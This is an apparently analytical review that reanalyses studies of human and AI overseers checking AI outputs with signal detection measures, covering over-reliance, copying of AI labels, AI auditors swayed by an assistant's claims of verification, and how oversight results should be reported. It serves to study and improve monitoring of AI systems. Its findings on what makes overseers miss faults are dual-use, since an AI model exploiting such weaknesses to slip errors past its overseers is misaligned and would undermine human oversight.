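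By these definitions, raters over-relied when they saw labels with reasons or confidence. Evidence alone was the only form of help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that both the form and the accuracy of the help affect reliance.

Help that meets this standard must raise d', but help that fails it may raise d' even more. A hypothetical group with an H of 90% and an F of 45% would have a d' of 1.41 and an accuracy of 76%, better than any of the ten groups. It would still count as over-relying because its F is above the unaided 38.5%.

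The definition of over-reliance has also shifted between studies. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up led by Jain, showed raters an AI's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They call this over-reliance, though raters with this help did no worse than unaided raters in either case.

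### Working out H and F

The researchers reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", so under advice scoring, H is the raters' accuracy where the AI was right, and F is 1 minus their accuracy where it was wrong. Unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time where the AI was right and 61.5% where it was wrong, so their H is 71.3% and their F is 38.5%. Raters with evidence alone were right 79.3% and 64.0% of the time, so their H is 79.3% and their F is 36.0%.

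For raters who saw evidence, reasons and labels, H was 86%, and F follows from their overall accuracy:

0.698 = 0.605 × 0.86 + 0.395 × (1 − F)

This gives an F of 55%. The published regression gives a second estimate. Where the AI was wrong, this group's log-odds of being right (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones) were 0.768 lower than the unaided group's. That lowers accuracy from 61.5% to about 43%, which gives an F of 57%. The two estimates are close enough for this purpose, and the table uses 55%. The last three rows are rougher because they rely partly on regression coefficients.

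| What raters saw | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 38.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 36.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasons and labels | 86% | 55% | 0.95 | −0.60 | 69.8% |
| All of these plus confidence | 84% | 54% | 0.89 | −0.55 | 69% |
| Labels and confidence only | 78% | 47% | 0.85 | −0.35 | 68% |
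| Debate | 69% | 41% | 0.72 | −0.13 | 64.9% |

The unaided group's c is negative (−0.14) because the sentences that the AI got right were also easier for people. It cannot reflect a willingness to trust the AI, because these raters never saw its output. This value is the baseline for the other rows.

Evidence raised d' by about 0.32 and barely changed c. Labels with evidence and reasons raised d' by only 0.10 and lowered c by 0.47. Raters who saw labels and confidence but no evidence had about the same d' as the unaided group. The labels made these raters more willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

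The estimated gain in d' from evidence is imprecise. Its 95% interval is very roughly 0.05 to 0.6, based on the published standard error for the gain in accuracy. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between evidence alone and evidence with reasons and labels.

### A third of the labels copied?

Raters who saw reasons and labels also saw the search results and evidence, so they had everything the evidence-only group had. Yet their d' was 0.95, compared with 1.18 for the evidence-only group. If that difference is real, the extra information made them worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

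Copying would explain the results for the group that saw reasons and labels. If these raters took the AI's label without further thought on 32% of the sentences and judged the rest as the evidence-only group did, H would be 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.793, or 86%, and F would be 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.36, or 56%. Both match the group's actual figures. These averages would be the same whether every rater copied about a third of the labels or about a third of the raters copied all of them.

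Other explanations fit too. The reasons may have been most persuasive where the AI was wrong, or the extra text may have left raters less time for the quotations. An evaluator could test the copying explanation by recording whether raters opened the sources and how long they spent on each sentence. It would be supported if raters agreed very quickly with both right and wrong labels.

### Did the raters accept too many labels?

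The label was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a rater should lean towards accepting it. At a d' of 0.95, the best criterion is ln(0.395/0.605)/0.95, or about −0.45. With that criterion, the group would have been right 70.0% of the time, only about 0.2 percentage points more than the 69.8% it achieved with its actual criterion of −0.60.

Telling these raters to be more sceptical would therefore not have helped. If that had lowered F to the unaided 38.5%, with d' unchanged, H would have dropped to about 75%. Their over-reliance, as the researchers define it, would have disappeared, but their accuracy would have fallen slightly, to 69.4%. The evidence-only group was also within a fraction of a point of its best threshold. On these figures, the 3.5-point gap between the two groups comes entirely from a difference in discrimination.

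This may also explain a puzzling result in the study's appendix. The researchers offered some new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. They expected the bonus to reduce over-reliance, as it had in earlier research, but raters who saw evidence, reasons and labels still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. These raters' threshold was already close to the best one for accuracy, so the bonus gave them a reason to read more carefully but little reason to accept fewer labels.

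The conclusion changes if accepting a wrong label is worse than rejecting a correct one. That is plausible when raters are there to catch the AI's mistakes, because a later comparison of their labels with the AI's won't reveal a mistake they share. The table shows the loss per 100 sentences, counting each rejected correct label as one unit.

| Cost of accepting a wrong label | No help | Evidence alone | Evidence, reasons and labels |
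|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 32.6 | 26.7 | 30.2 |
| 2 units | 47.8 | 41.0 | 51.9 |
| 3 units | 63.0 | 55.2 | 73.6 |

Once accepting a wrong label is about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the group with reasons and labels does worse than people with no help at all. If it is twice as bad, the group's best criterion would be +0.28, far from −0.60. Moving both aided groups to their best criteria would then shrink the gap between them from 10.9 units to about 5. About half of the gap would therefore be due to the criterion, and "over-reliance" would be a fair name for that half.

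Evidence alone does better than the other two for every weighting of the two errors in the table. Labels with reasons do better than evidence alone only if rejecting a correct label is nearly twice as bad as accepting a wrong one.

### Unsure answers and unseen labels

Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", and the researchers counted this as wrong. Under advice scoring, an unsure answer is therefore a miss when the AI is right and a false alarm when the AI is wrong, so it lowers d' in both cases. Help that only made raters more willing to give a definite answer would appear to improve their discrimination.

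The effect could be large. If 5% of the unaided group's answers were unsure and none of the evidence group's were, leaving out the unsure answers would raise the unaided d' from 0.85 to about 1.05 and remove more than half of the apparent gain from evidence. Counting the unsure answers in each group would show how large the effect is.

A second follow-up led by Jain had a similar problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that their software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers on one set of questions because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of answers from one of the aided groups. This difference accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the help on those questions, and they corrected the error before publishing.

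The evidence-only and search-only groups never saw the AI's label, so they could not accept or reject it, and their H and F measure only how often their answers happened to match it. Their d' still fairly summarizes how well they did on the two sets of sentences, but their c is weak evidence about trust. Raters who saw the quotations may have guessed the label from them, because the quotations came from an output that supported it.

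The rates also pool raters who may have used different criteria, and such pooling usually makes d' too low. If labels led some raters to copy but didn't affect others, pooling would account for part of the gap between the two aided groups.

The published figures can't be scored by item because they are split by whether the AI was right, not by whether the sentence was accurate. As a result, a change in item-scored bias can look like a gain in advice-scored discrimination. Suppose that 200 of the 280 sentences were accurate and that the AI erred equally often on accurate and false sentences. Raters with an item-scored d' of 0.8 who moved their criterion from +0.3 to +0.8 would call more sentences accurate. Because most sentences were accurate, the raters would be right more often, going from about 70% to 73% both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Their advice-scored d' would rise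 from 1.03 to 1.23, although they had become no better at telling accurate sentences from false ones.

### Practised raters and the combined result

In a later wave, the researchers opened the task to people who had taken part before, many of whom were by then well practiced. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including labels and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than unaided raters (p = 0.004). When raters did not see the confidence figure, the decline was not significant.

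The copying account also fits this result. If a rater who is right 74.1% of the time copies the label on a random 30% of sentences, and the label is right 60.5% of the time, the rater's accuracy falls to 70.0%. In the first wave, the benefit of the evidence could offset that loss. Practised raters seem to have gained too little from the evidence to offset it, perhaps because they had learned to find the same sources themselves. This comparison is less clean than the earlier one because the same people could take part in several groups.

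The checker's full output also lowered the accuracy of the combined system, in which the AI labels the sentences it is confident about and a majority vote of raters decides the other 280. The system was right on 90.3% of all 1,918 sentences with unaided raters in the later wave, 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, and 88.9% with raters who saw the full output.

The highest combined accuracy in the study was 91.3%, from a separate run of the evidence condition that collected more ratings per sentence and was again open to earlier participants. That is two points above the 89.3% from the first unaided raters, but practice and the extra ratings may account for much of the difference. In the later wave, where the unaided raters had also had practice, evidence added only 0.2 points.

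Combining people and AI has worked less well elsewhere. Shi and colleagues tried it on 3,957 items from eight sets of safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception and refusing dangerous instructions. With one form of help, raters saw three candidate answers with reasons, and with the other they worked through a list of smaller questions that the AI had mostly answered already. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of three-person votes fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first form and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points, respectively. These figures cannot be converted into d' because many of the tasks have more than two answers. The records also do not show that people were assigned to the groups at random. Even the best rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer in each of 260 setups averaged 0.3 points below whichever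 of the two was more accurate alone.

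## Experiments that measured both quantities

Readers must calculate d' and c from the fact-checking study's accuracy figures. Three papers from 2026 report both quantities or give rates that convert directly to them. Their overseers were people solving word puzzles, people judging cases such as skin lesions and news headlines, and AI models auditing restaurant recommendations. Two of the papers conclude that the AI's contribution shifted the criterion but did not change discrimination, while the third identifies poor discrimination as the main problem. In each case, the figures support a more cautious conclusion than the paper draws.

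### Recommendations in a word puzzle

Benk and Miller used a theme-spotting task with sets of 16 words, some containing misleading hints at a theme that wasn't there. Each person did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it, using one of five designs. One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group had the exploration tools but no recommendation.

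| Design | Change in c from no AI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | −0.46 to −0.22 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.09 |
| Exploration tools alone | −0.09 | −0.21 to +0.03 |

Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the designs. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" and that designs without them keep people's evidence standards stable. The second claim has weaker support than the first. Only the version with an explanation differed clearly from the others. The gap between exploration tools alone and a recommendation alone was only 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the groups were of similar size, so the data do not clearly separate the two.

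The null result for d' is only weak evidence that discrimination did not improve. Sampling error is twice as large for d' as for c, so a standard error of 0.06 for differences in c implies roughly 0.12 for differences in d'. A gain in d' would have had to be about 0.34 to have an 80% chance of being detected. An adviser that is right 70% of the time could hardly produce a gain that large, because on Meyer and Kuchar's figures even perfect use of it would raise a d' of 1 only to about 1.3.

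The criterion here measures how readily people say that a theme is present, not how readily they accept advice, so someone who overrules an AI that says "absent" also lowers c. The baseline c was +1.16, which is very strict. At a d' of 1, a person with that criterion would find 25% of the themes and raise false alarms on 5% of the other sets. If half the sets contained the theme, this person would be right 60% of the time. Lowering c by 0.19 would raise that to 62%, and lowering it by 0.34 would raise it to 64%. The recommendations may therefore have reduced a bias that people already had. But a strict criterion may be right for the forensic analysts Benk and Miller have in mind, for whom a false accusation is worse than a missed suspect.

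People may have copied the recommendation on some puzzles without changing their standard of evidence on the rest. If the same person copied an adviser that is right 70% of the time, with balanced errors, on a random tenth of the puzzles and judged the others as before, their c would fall by 0.17 and their d' by 0.08. If they copied it on a fifth, c would fall by 0.32 and d' by 0.11. These shifts in c are close to the published ones, and the experiment could not have detected such small changes in d'. People who saw only the recommendation were also the fastest, at 29 seconds per puzzle, compared with 49 seconds for those who had only the exploration tools. Their speed fits copying, although they also had less to explore.

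Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d' but did not differ in c. This does not test the claim, since it does not show whether recommendations moved c as far in people with more knowledge as in people with less. The participants were also lay people recruited online.

### A better adviser and more trials

Advice clearly raised d' in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), a set of four experiments from Paderborn University. In these, 131 people sorted 216 images, either geometric shapes that followed a hidden rule or a mix of real photographs and AI-generated pictures. They first worked alone and then, in a later session, with what they believed was AI advice. The advice was about 90% accurate at the start and end of the session, but its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in three successive middle blocks.

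On average, d' was almost 0.9 higher with advice. It was about 2.0 while the advice was good and between 1.3 and 1.4 during the bad stretch. An adviser with 90% accuracy and balanced errors has a d' of 2.56, so partial copying could explain this gain. In the good stretches, people would have done better by copying every label. Compared with the unaided session, d' rose by 1.4 to 1.5 on images with correct advice and fell by 0.6 to 0.7 on images with wrong advice. Some of the overall gain may also come from practice, because everyone did the unaided session first and nobody repeated the task without advice.

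The researchers told half of the participants to stay sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This did not help, as d' rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other. The sceptical group gained slightly less from correct advice and was harmed only slightly less, if at all, by wrong advice.

These results do not contradict those of Benk and Miller. Both experiments used item scoring, but the Paderborn adviser was much better for most of the session, and each person gave over 200 verdicts with its help. An experiment with a weak adviser and ten puzzles per person could have missed a real effect on d'.

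### Switching to the AI or asking someone else

*Beyond AI advice* used 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people to compare switching to the AI's answer with asking a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer. Asking a second person was more accurate by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and the gain ranged from almost nothing to 6.6 points depending on the dataset. A second person was needed in 20% to 49% of cases.

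| Who settles the disagreement | Sides with the AI when it is right | Sides with the AI when it is wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, shown the AI's answer | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| A second person, not shown it | 71% | 53% | 0.48 | −0.31 |

The two rows have nearly the same d' but very different criteria. In every 100 cases, there were about 34 disagreements, and the AI was right in 21 of them. At the rates in the table, advised people settle 17.5 of the 34 correctly and second people settle 21.0. If advised people kept their d' of 0.43 but had a criterion of −0.31, they would settle 20.7 correctly, so about nine-tenths of the second person's advantage comes from the criterion. Taking the AI's answer every time would also settle 21 correctly, without using anyone else's time.

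The paper's abstract instead emphasizes that people "cannot discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect AI advice". The main text gives two reasons, poor discrimination and too little use of advice. The researchers identify them by calculating, for each dataset, which combinations of d' and c would let advised people match the second-person procedure. These combinations depend on how good people are at the task. If a person is right with probability p and their errors are independent of the AI's, they agree with the AI with probability p when it is right and 1 − p when it is wrong, so their d' is 2 × z(p).

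For book reviews, where unaided people were right 88% of the time, the formula gives 2.35. Advised people already had a nearly neutral criterion there, so only a large improvement in discrimination could have closed the gap. For hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, it gives 0.05, so accepting more advice would have been enough to close the gap. The researchers' diagnosis is therefore right for some datasets, even though the criterion explains most of the gap in the pooled figures.

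Those pooled figures are also rough, because they average over tasks with different levels of d' and c and don't weight each case by how often people disagreed on it. The paper's accuracy results provide a check on them. When the AI was right, accuracy was 15.9 points higher than unaided people's with the second-person procedure and 5.5 points higher for advised people. When the AI was wrong, it was 17.2 and 5.3 points lower. Dividing these differences by the share of cases in dispute shows how often each group sided with the AI in those cases. The second person did so about 58% of the time when the AI was right and 30% when it was wrong, compared with 20% and 9% for advised people. These rates give a d' of about 0.7 for the second person and 0.5 for advised people, and a c of about +0.2 and +1.1. On these figures, the criterion accounts for about 70% of the advantage, and discrimination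 plays a larger part than in the pooled figures.

The method of estimating acceptance may also exaggerate people's reluctance. In the four datasets without first answers, the researchers set the acceptance rate for a case to zero if everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI. Nobody had refused advice in those cases, because there was no disagreement to settle. If such cases make up 40% of those averaged and the true acceptance rate in the rest is 50%, the average is 30%. Unanimous agreement is probably more common when the AI is right, so the zeros would lower H more than F and also reduce d'.

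The second person's c of −0.31 also cannot measure trust in the AI, since this person never saw its answer. It reflects which cases ended in dispute. The second person agreed with the AI in more than half of the cases where it was wrong, which suggests that the cases that misled the AI often misled people too. Advised people, unlike the second person, had an answer of their own to defend.

### AI overseers that grew more suspicious

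Chen and colleagues tested AI models instead of people. Five models each judged a correct and a faulty recommendation for each of 19 restaurant-recommendation tasks. The recommending assistant gave either no account of its checks, a four-step summary, a seven-step account covering every requirement, or an eight-step account that added a claim to have re-examined one requirement. In the faulty recommendations, that was the requirement the restaurant violated. The reviews shown always included the one that revealed the fault. With repeats, this produced 4,551 usable judgments.

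When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, accuracy fell because the overseers became more suspicious of sound work. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%, and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The worry about such accounts is the opposite, that they make overseers gullible.

The models differed widely. The table shows how often each rejected a correct recommendation.

| Overseer | Unlabelled reviews, no account | Unlabelled reviews, longest account | Labelled reviews, no account | Labelled reviews, longest account |
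|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% and 26% | 30% and 37% | flat | flat |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the overseers were more suspicious but no less able. The d' values give that conclusion little support because the hit rates are so close to 100%. Pooled d' rose from 2.42 with no account to 2.68 with the longest, but z(H) was calculated from about four misses among 285 faulty recommendations with no account, and from no misses among 285 with the longest. With no misses in 285, the true d' could be anything above about 2.1.

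The problem is worse for single models. Qwen's published c of −2.05 and false-alarm rate of 96% imply a z(H) of 2.38, the highest value that the correction for extreme rates allows with 57 faulty items. Its d' is therefore 0.7, down from 2.2 with no account, while Gemma's rises from 1.9 to 2.2. The pooled value is stable even though Qwen's falls steeply. Qwen's ability to tell faulty work from sound work may not have declined, since a hit rate of 100% cannot rise further as a model becomes more inclined to reject work. But a model that rejects 96% of sound work and all faulty work is nearly useless as a filter, and its verdicts cannot show how well it could tell the two apart.

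The models still named the violated requirement in nearly all of their catches as the accounts grew longer, which is better evidence that detection remained intact.

Whether the extra rejections are worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues work this out for 1,000 items, half of them faulty. With no account, the overseers miss 7 faulty items and reject 195 sound ones. With a detailed account, they miss none and reject 300. If both errors count equally, the total rises from 202 to 300. The detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least fifteen times as bad as a false alarm, because it prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms.

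The break-even point of fifteen is uncertain because it depends on the same four misses. They are compatible with a true miss rate as low as about 0.4%, which would put the break-even point at about 50, or as high as about 3.6%, which would put it at about 6. The break-even point also depends on the base rate. If only a tenth of the items were faulty, the detailed account would prevent 1.4 misses per 1,000 items and add 189 false alarms, so it would break even only if a miss were 135 times as bad as a false alarm.

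Chen and colleagues think the models responded to the claims of verification rather than the length of the text. One of their arguments is that false alarms stopped rising between the seven-step and eight-step accounts. But the two are almost equally long, so an effect of length would have levelled off there too. A long account with no claims of verification would be a better test.

The experiment also tested only single violations, with the evidence against them in plain view. A confident account did not make these models ignore a review they could read, but the experiment did not test faults that take effort to find, which are the ones that worry people most.

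### Information about individual cases

In the same experiment, labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about two-thirds. Chen and colleagues treat this as removing part of the shift in criterion, but it looks at least as much like better discrimination. With the longest account, labels raised Qwen's computed d' from 0.7 to 2.0 and Gemma's from 2.2 to 2.9, because false alarms fell while both models still caught every fault. This is expected, since an overseer cannot confirm a recommendation from unlabelled reviews that could describe any of four restaurants.

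The models' stated reasons are consistent with this. Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms came with a complaint that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and this complaint disappeared when labels were added. About half of the remaining false alarms treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed it. In MiniMax and Qwen, such rejections became more common as the accounts grew longer, so they may reflect a real change in how much proof these models demanded.

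An overseer can also learn about an individual case from an adviser's confidence, if that confidence is higher when the adviser is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this in *How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 110 people which of four colours of dots was the most common in a short animation. People answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the correct colour. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

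Li and Steyvers measured the quality of the confidence figures by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random right answer from the AI carries more confidence than a random wrong one. They also worked out how well an ideal person could use such an adviser. Let p be the person's unaided accuracy, q the AI's accuracy, and D the distance between the AI's confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations. The ideal person follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance of being right than p. In the notation used here, that gives

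r = [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))] / D − D/2

H = 1 − Φ(r) and F = 1 − Φ(r + D)

accuracy = q × H + p × [q × (1 − H) + (1 − q) × (1 − F)]

H is the share of right AI answers that the ideal person follows, and F is the share of wrong ones, so this person's d' for advice equals D. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each group's average unaided accuracy.

| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Ideal person |
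|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people as much as the best of the four advisers that were right 66% of the time, and more than the other three. An organisation that chose its adviser by accuracy alone could easily pick a less useful one.

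The experiment reports no H or F for people's decisions, but their accuracy is enough to show that they discriminated. Someone who took the AI's answer on a random share of trials would score between their own accuracy and the AI's. In the fourth row, that range is 53% to 66%, but people reached 78%, so they must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They may also have accepted more advice overall, but the accuracy figures can't show this.

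People came within about four points of the ideal in every group. That ideal is somewhat lenient because it assumes that people are equally sure of every answer, and they can do better by noticing when they are guessing. Even so, participants used the confidence figures far better than Bartlett and McCarley's participants used an aid's strength of evidence in a similar task with dots. Immediate feedback on every trial may have helped them learn how far to trust the figures. Overseers of real AI work seldom get such feedback, and few advisers have confidence figures with an AUC near 0.99.

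Other experiments suggest that displays can help people find errors, but these experiments do not separate discrimination from bias. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. The design of the display affected error detection. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, reported in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022) asked 187 people to compare five CVs with the data an AI had taken from them. Some participants saw coloured links between each entry and its source, along with the AI's estimate of whether the entry was right. This group caught 93% of the errors, compared with 88% for those without these aids.

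The estimates were low only for entries that were wrong, so the display nearly revealed the answers. Better discrimination is a likely explanation for the gain. But the researchers defined performance as the share of errors caught and did not report false alarms. A display that marks doubtful entries could also make people more willing to flag correct ones.

The same gap affects their other main result. People caught 94% of the errors when 40% of entries were wrong, and 88% when 10% were wrong. Suppose the false alarm rate was 5% in the first case. If it was 2% in the second, d' was about the same in both and only the criterion differed, as usually happens when targets are rare. If it was still 5%, people were worse at telling wrong entries from right ones when errors were rarer.

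### Opposite criteria from the same verdicts

People in *Beyond AI advice* look stubborn (c = +0.63), while raters in the fact-checking study who saw evidence, reasons and labels look credulous (c = −0.60). Most of this difference comes from the scoring, because the first figure covers only disagreements with the AI, whereas the second also counts every case where a rater would have agreed with the AI anyway.

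The figures from *Beyond AI advice* can be put on the same footing. In every 100 cases, the AI was right in 77, and people's first answers conflicted with it in 21 of those. It was wrong in 23, and first answers conflicted with it in 13. People switched to 34% of the right answers they had disagreed with and 20% of the wrong ones, so

H = (56 + 0.34 × 21) / 77 = 82%

F = (10 + 0.20 × 13) / 23 = 55%

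These rates give a d' of 0.80 and a c of −0.52, close to the fact-checkers' 0.95 and −0.60. The same verdicts yield a criterion of +0.63 or −0.52, depending on whether the evaluator includes the cases where nobody had to change their mind. A reader comparing the two published patterns would see a difference in attitude that may not exist.

Benk and Miller's result cannot be converted in this way without knowing how often people agreed with right and wrong recommendations. The lower c they found is compatible with people accepting more advice, less advice or the same amount, depending on how often the AI marked a theme as present.

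Once scoring is taken into account, the experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. The clearest signs of better discrimination came when overseers received information relevant to the individual case, such as quotations in the fact-checking study, restaurant names on reviews, or confidence figures that were low when the AI was wrong. General encouragement to be sceptical produced no such gain at Paderborn. In the 16 conditions with explanations that *Beyond AI advice* examined, neither d' nor c moved in a consistent direction, perhaps because many explanations only highlight words that the person can already read.

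More skilled participants did not reliably have a better criterion. Benk and Miller's more knowledgeable participants had a higher d' than the others but the same c. *Beyond AI advice* found no systematic difference between its strong and weak performers in discrimination or in bias towards advice.

The shift went in different directions in the two experiments, and the reason remains unclear. The AI's reasons and labels appear to have made human fact-checkers more willing to agree with it, while long accounts made three of the five AI overseers reject more of the assistant's recommendations. People and models may respond differently, but the tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues told their overseers that they were independent reviewers and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and showed them the decisive evidence. The fact-checkers had search results that might not settle the question.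 Having people judge the same recommendations would have been the most direct way to test whether people and models differ, but Chen and colleagues did not do this.

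## Reporting the results

Readers can check a claim about oversight only if the evaluator publishes the numbers behind it. Chen and colleagues, for example, report a hit rate of 0.99, which could mean two, three or four misses among 285 faulty recommendations. Reporting four counts per condition would have shown the exact number of misses.

### What to report and why

| What to report | Why readers need it |
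|---|---|
| The four counts for each condition, plus unsure, unreadable and excluded answers | They can recalculate every other measure and see whether exclusions fell mostly on one group |
| The scoring used and which response is positive | The sign of c depends on it, and item scoring and advice scoring can move in opposite directions |
| H and F, with intervals | These show what overseers did, with no assumption about bell curves |
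| d' and c with intervals, or the ROC curve | These separate discrimination from bias, and a curve also shows whether the equal-width formulas fit |
| The overseer alone, the AI alone and the two together | A pair can beat the overseer and still do worse than the AI |
| The base rate in the study and the one expected in use | Accuracy and precision can change greatly between the two |
| Expected cost at stated cost ratios | An organisation has to choose an arrangement, and d' alone cannot tell it which |
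| Results by rater and by item | An average can hide a rater who rejects everything or a fault that everyone misses |

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 judgments on faulty items and 200 on sound ones in each of three conditions. The evaluator scores by item and counts rejection as the positive response. In real use, 1% of items will be faulty. Losses are given per 1,000 items in real use, and each false alarm counts as one unit.

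| | Overseers alone | AI alone | Overseers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items rejected / approved | 140 / 60 | 180 / 20 | 160 / 40 |
| Sound items rejected / approved | 60 / 140 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 120 |
| H (95% interval) | 70% (63–76%) | 90% (85–93%) | 80% (74–85%) |
| F (95% interval) | 30% (24–37%) | 50% (43–57%) | 40% (33–47%) |
| d' | 1.05 ± 0.26 | 1.28 ± 0.29 | 1.09 ± 0.26 |
| c | 0.00 ± 0.13 | −0.64 ± 0.15 | −0.29 ± 0.13 |
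| Cost if a miss is 10 times as bad | 327 | 505 | 416 |
| Cost if a miss is 200 times as bad | 897 | 695 | 796 |

All three arrangements are right 70% of the time on the study's batch, in which half the items are faulty, so accuracy would not have distinguished them. In use, the advice prevents one miss per 1,000 items and adds 99 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At the lower ratio in the cost rows, approving everything with no oversight would total 100 units, less than any of the three arrangements.

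The intervals treat all judgments as independent, which real judgments seldom are, so a real study should take them from the regression with rater and item effects. Chen and colleagues also show a simple check on items, repeating their main analysis 19 times with a different task left out each time. The estimated effect of a more elaborate account on the odds of a false alarm stayed between 1.40 and 1.49 per step, so no single task was responsible for the result.

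### From the test to real use

Suppose overseers catch 90% of faulty items and reject 10% of sound ones. If half the items in the test are faulty, 90% of their rejections are right. In use, only 1% of items are faulty, so 10,000 items include 100 faulty ones and 9,900 sound ones. At the same rates, the overseers catch 90 faults, miss 10 and reject 990 sound items. Only 90 of their 1,080 rejections are right, or about 8%. In general,

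share of rejections that are right = b × H / [b × H + (1 − b) × F]

where b is the base rate in use. Accuracy is 90% in both settings, so it gives no warning of the change.

This conversion assumes that overseers keep the same criterion, but they usually become more reluctant to reject items when faults are rare. These overseers have a d' of 2.56 and a c of zero. If c rises to +0.75, they catch 70 of the 100 faults and reject about 209 sound items, so a quarter of their rejections are right, but they miss three times as many faults as they did with a c of zero. If the organisation wants half of all rejections to be right, c has to rise to about +1.3, and the overseers catch only 49 of the faults. An evaluator should publish the conversion for at least two criteria, the one measured in the test and a higher one plausible in use.

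Sensitivity carries over outside the test better than the criterion does, because it depends mainly on how different faulty and sound items look and how well the overseer can see the difference. The criterion depends on how many faults overseers expect and how bad they think each mistake is, and both tend to change outside the test. Gaube and colleagues also mention workplace productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, which would raise the criterion even if faults were as common as in the test.

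Neither measure carries over if the task changes. Faults in use may be subtler than the planted ones, or a new version of the adviser may make different mistakes. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring and may lose the expertise they need for oversight as they leave more of the work to AI. A one-hour test with fresh experts would reveal neither problem. The evaluator should therefore state the AI's version, the kinds of fault, the time allowed per item and the length of the session, so that readers can tell when the results no longer apply.

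### Which claims the results permit

The last column applies each claim to the example above, comparing overseers with and without the AI.

| Claim | Evidence required | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| "More sensitive" | The interval for the change in d', or in the area under the ROC curve, excludes zero | Not supported: +0.05 (−0.32 to +0.42) |
| "More cautious" | The interval for the change in c excludes zero | Supported, in the sense of readier to reject: −0.29 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
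| "Relies more" | Overseers agree with or switch to the advice more often than a baseline without it predicts | Unknown, because the study scored only by item |
| "Better at these costs" | Expected cost is lower at a stated base rate and cost ratio, and the interval excludes zero | Not supported even at 200 to 1: a saving of 101 units (−91 to +293) |
| "No difference detected" | The interval includes zero, and the evaluator prints it | Supported for d' |

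"Readier to reject" is clearer than "more cautious", which can describe overseers whose criteria have opposite signs. An overseer who rejects on slight suspicion is cautious about letting faults through, while one who demands proof is cautious about rejecting sound work. "Readier to reject" is also safer because it describes only behaviour, and one cannot tell from c whether overseers lowered their threshold or the items came to look more suspicious.

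The example also shows why a claim of greater reliance on the AI needs its own evidence. Copying the AI's label on a random half of the items would produce exactly these hit and false-alarm rates, but so would becoming more suspicious of every item and very slightly more discerning. Comparing the same verdicts with the AI's labels would show which had happened.

Failing to detect a change in sensitivity does not show that there was none. An evaluator who wants to claim that advice left sensitivity practically unchanged should decide beforehand how small a change would not matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.2 in d' and hit and false-alarm rates near 80% and 20%, each group needs at least 780 independent judgments of signal cases and as many of noise cases, and more if the measured change is not exactly zero.

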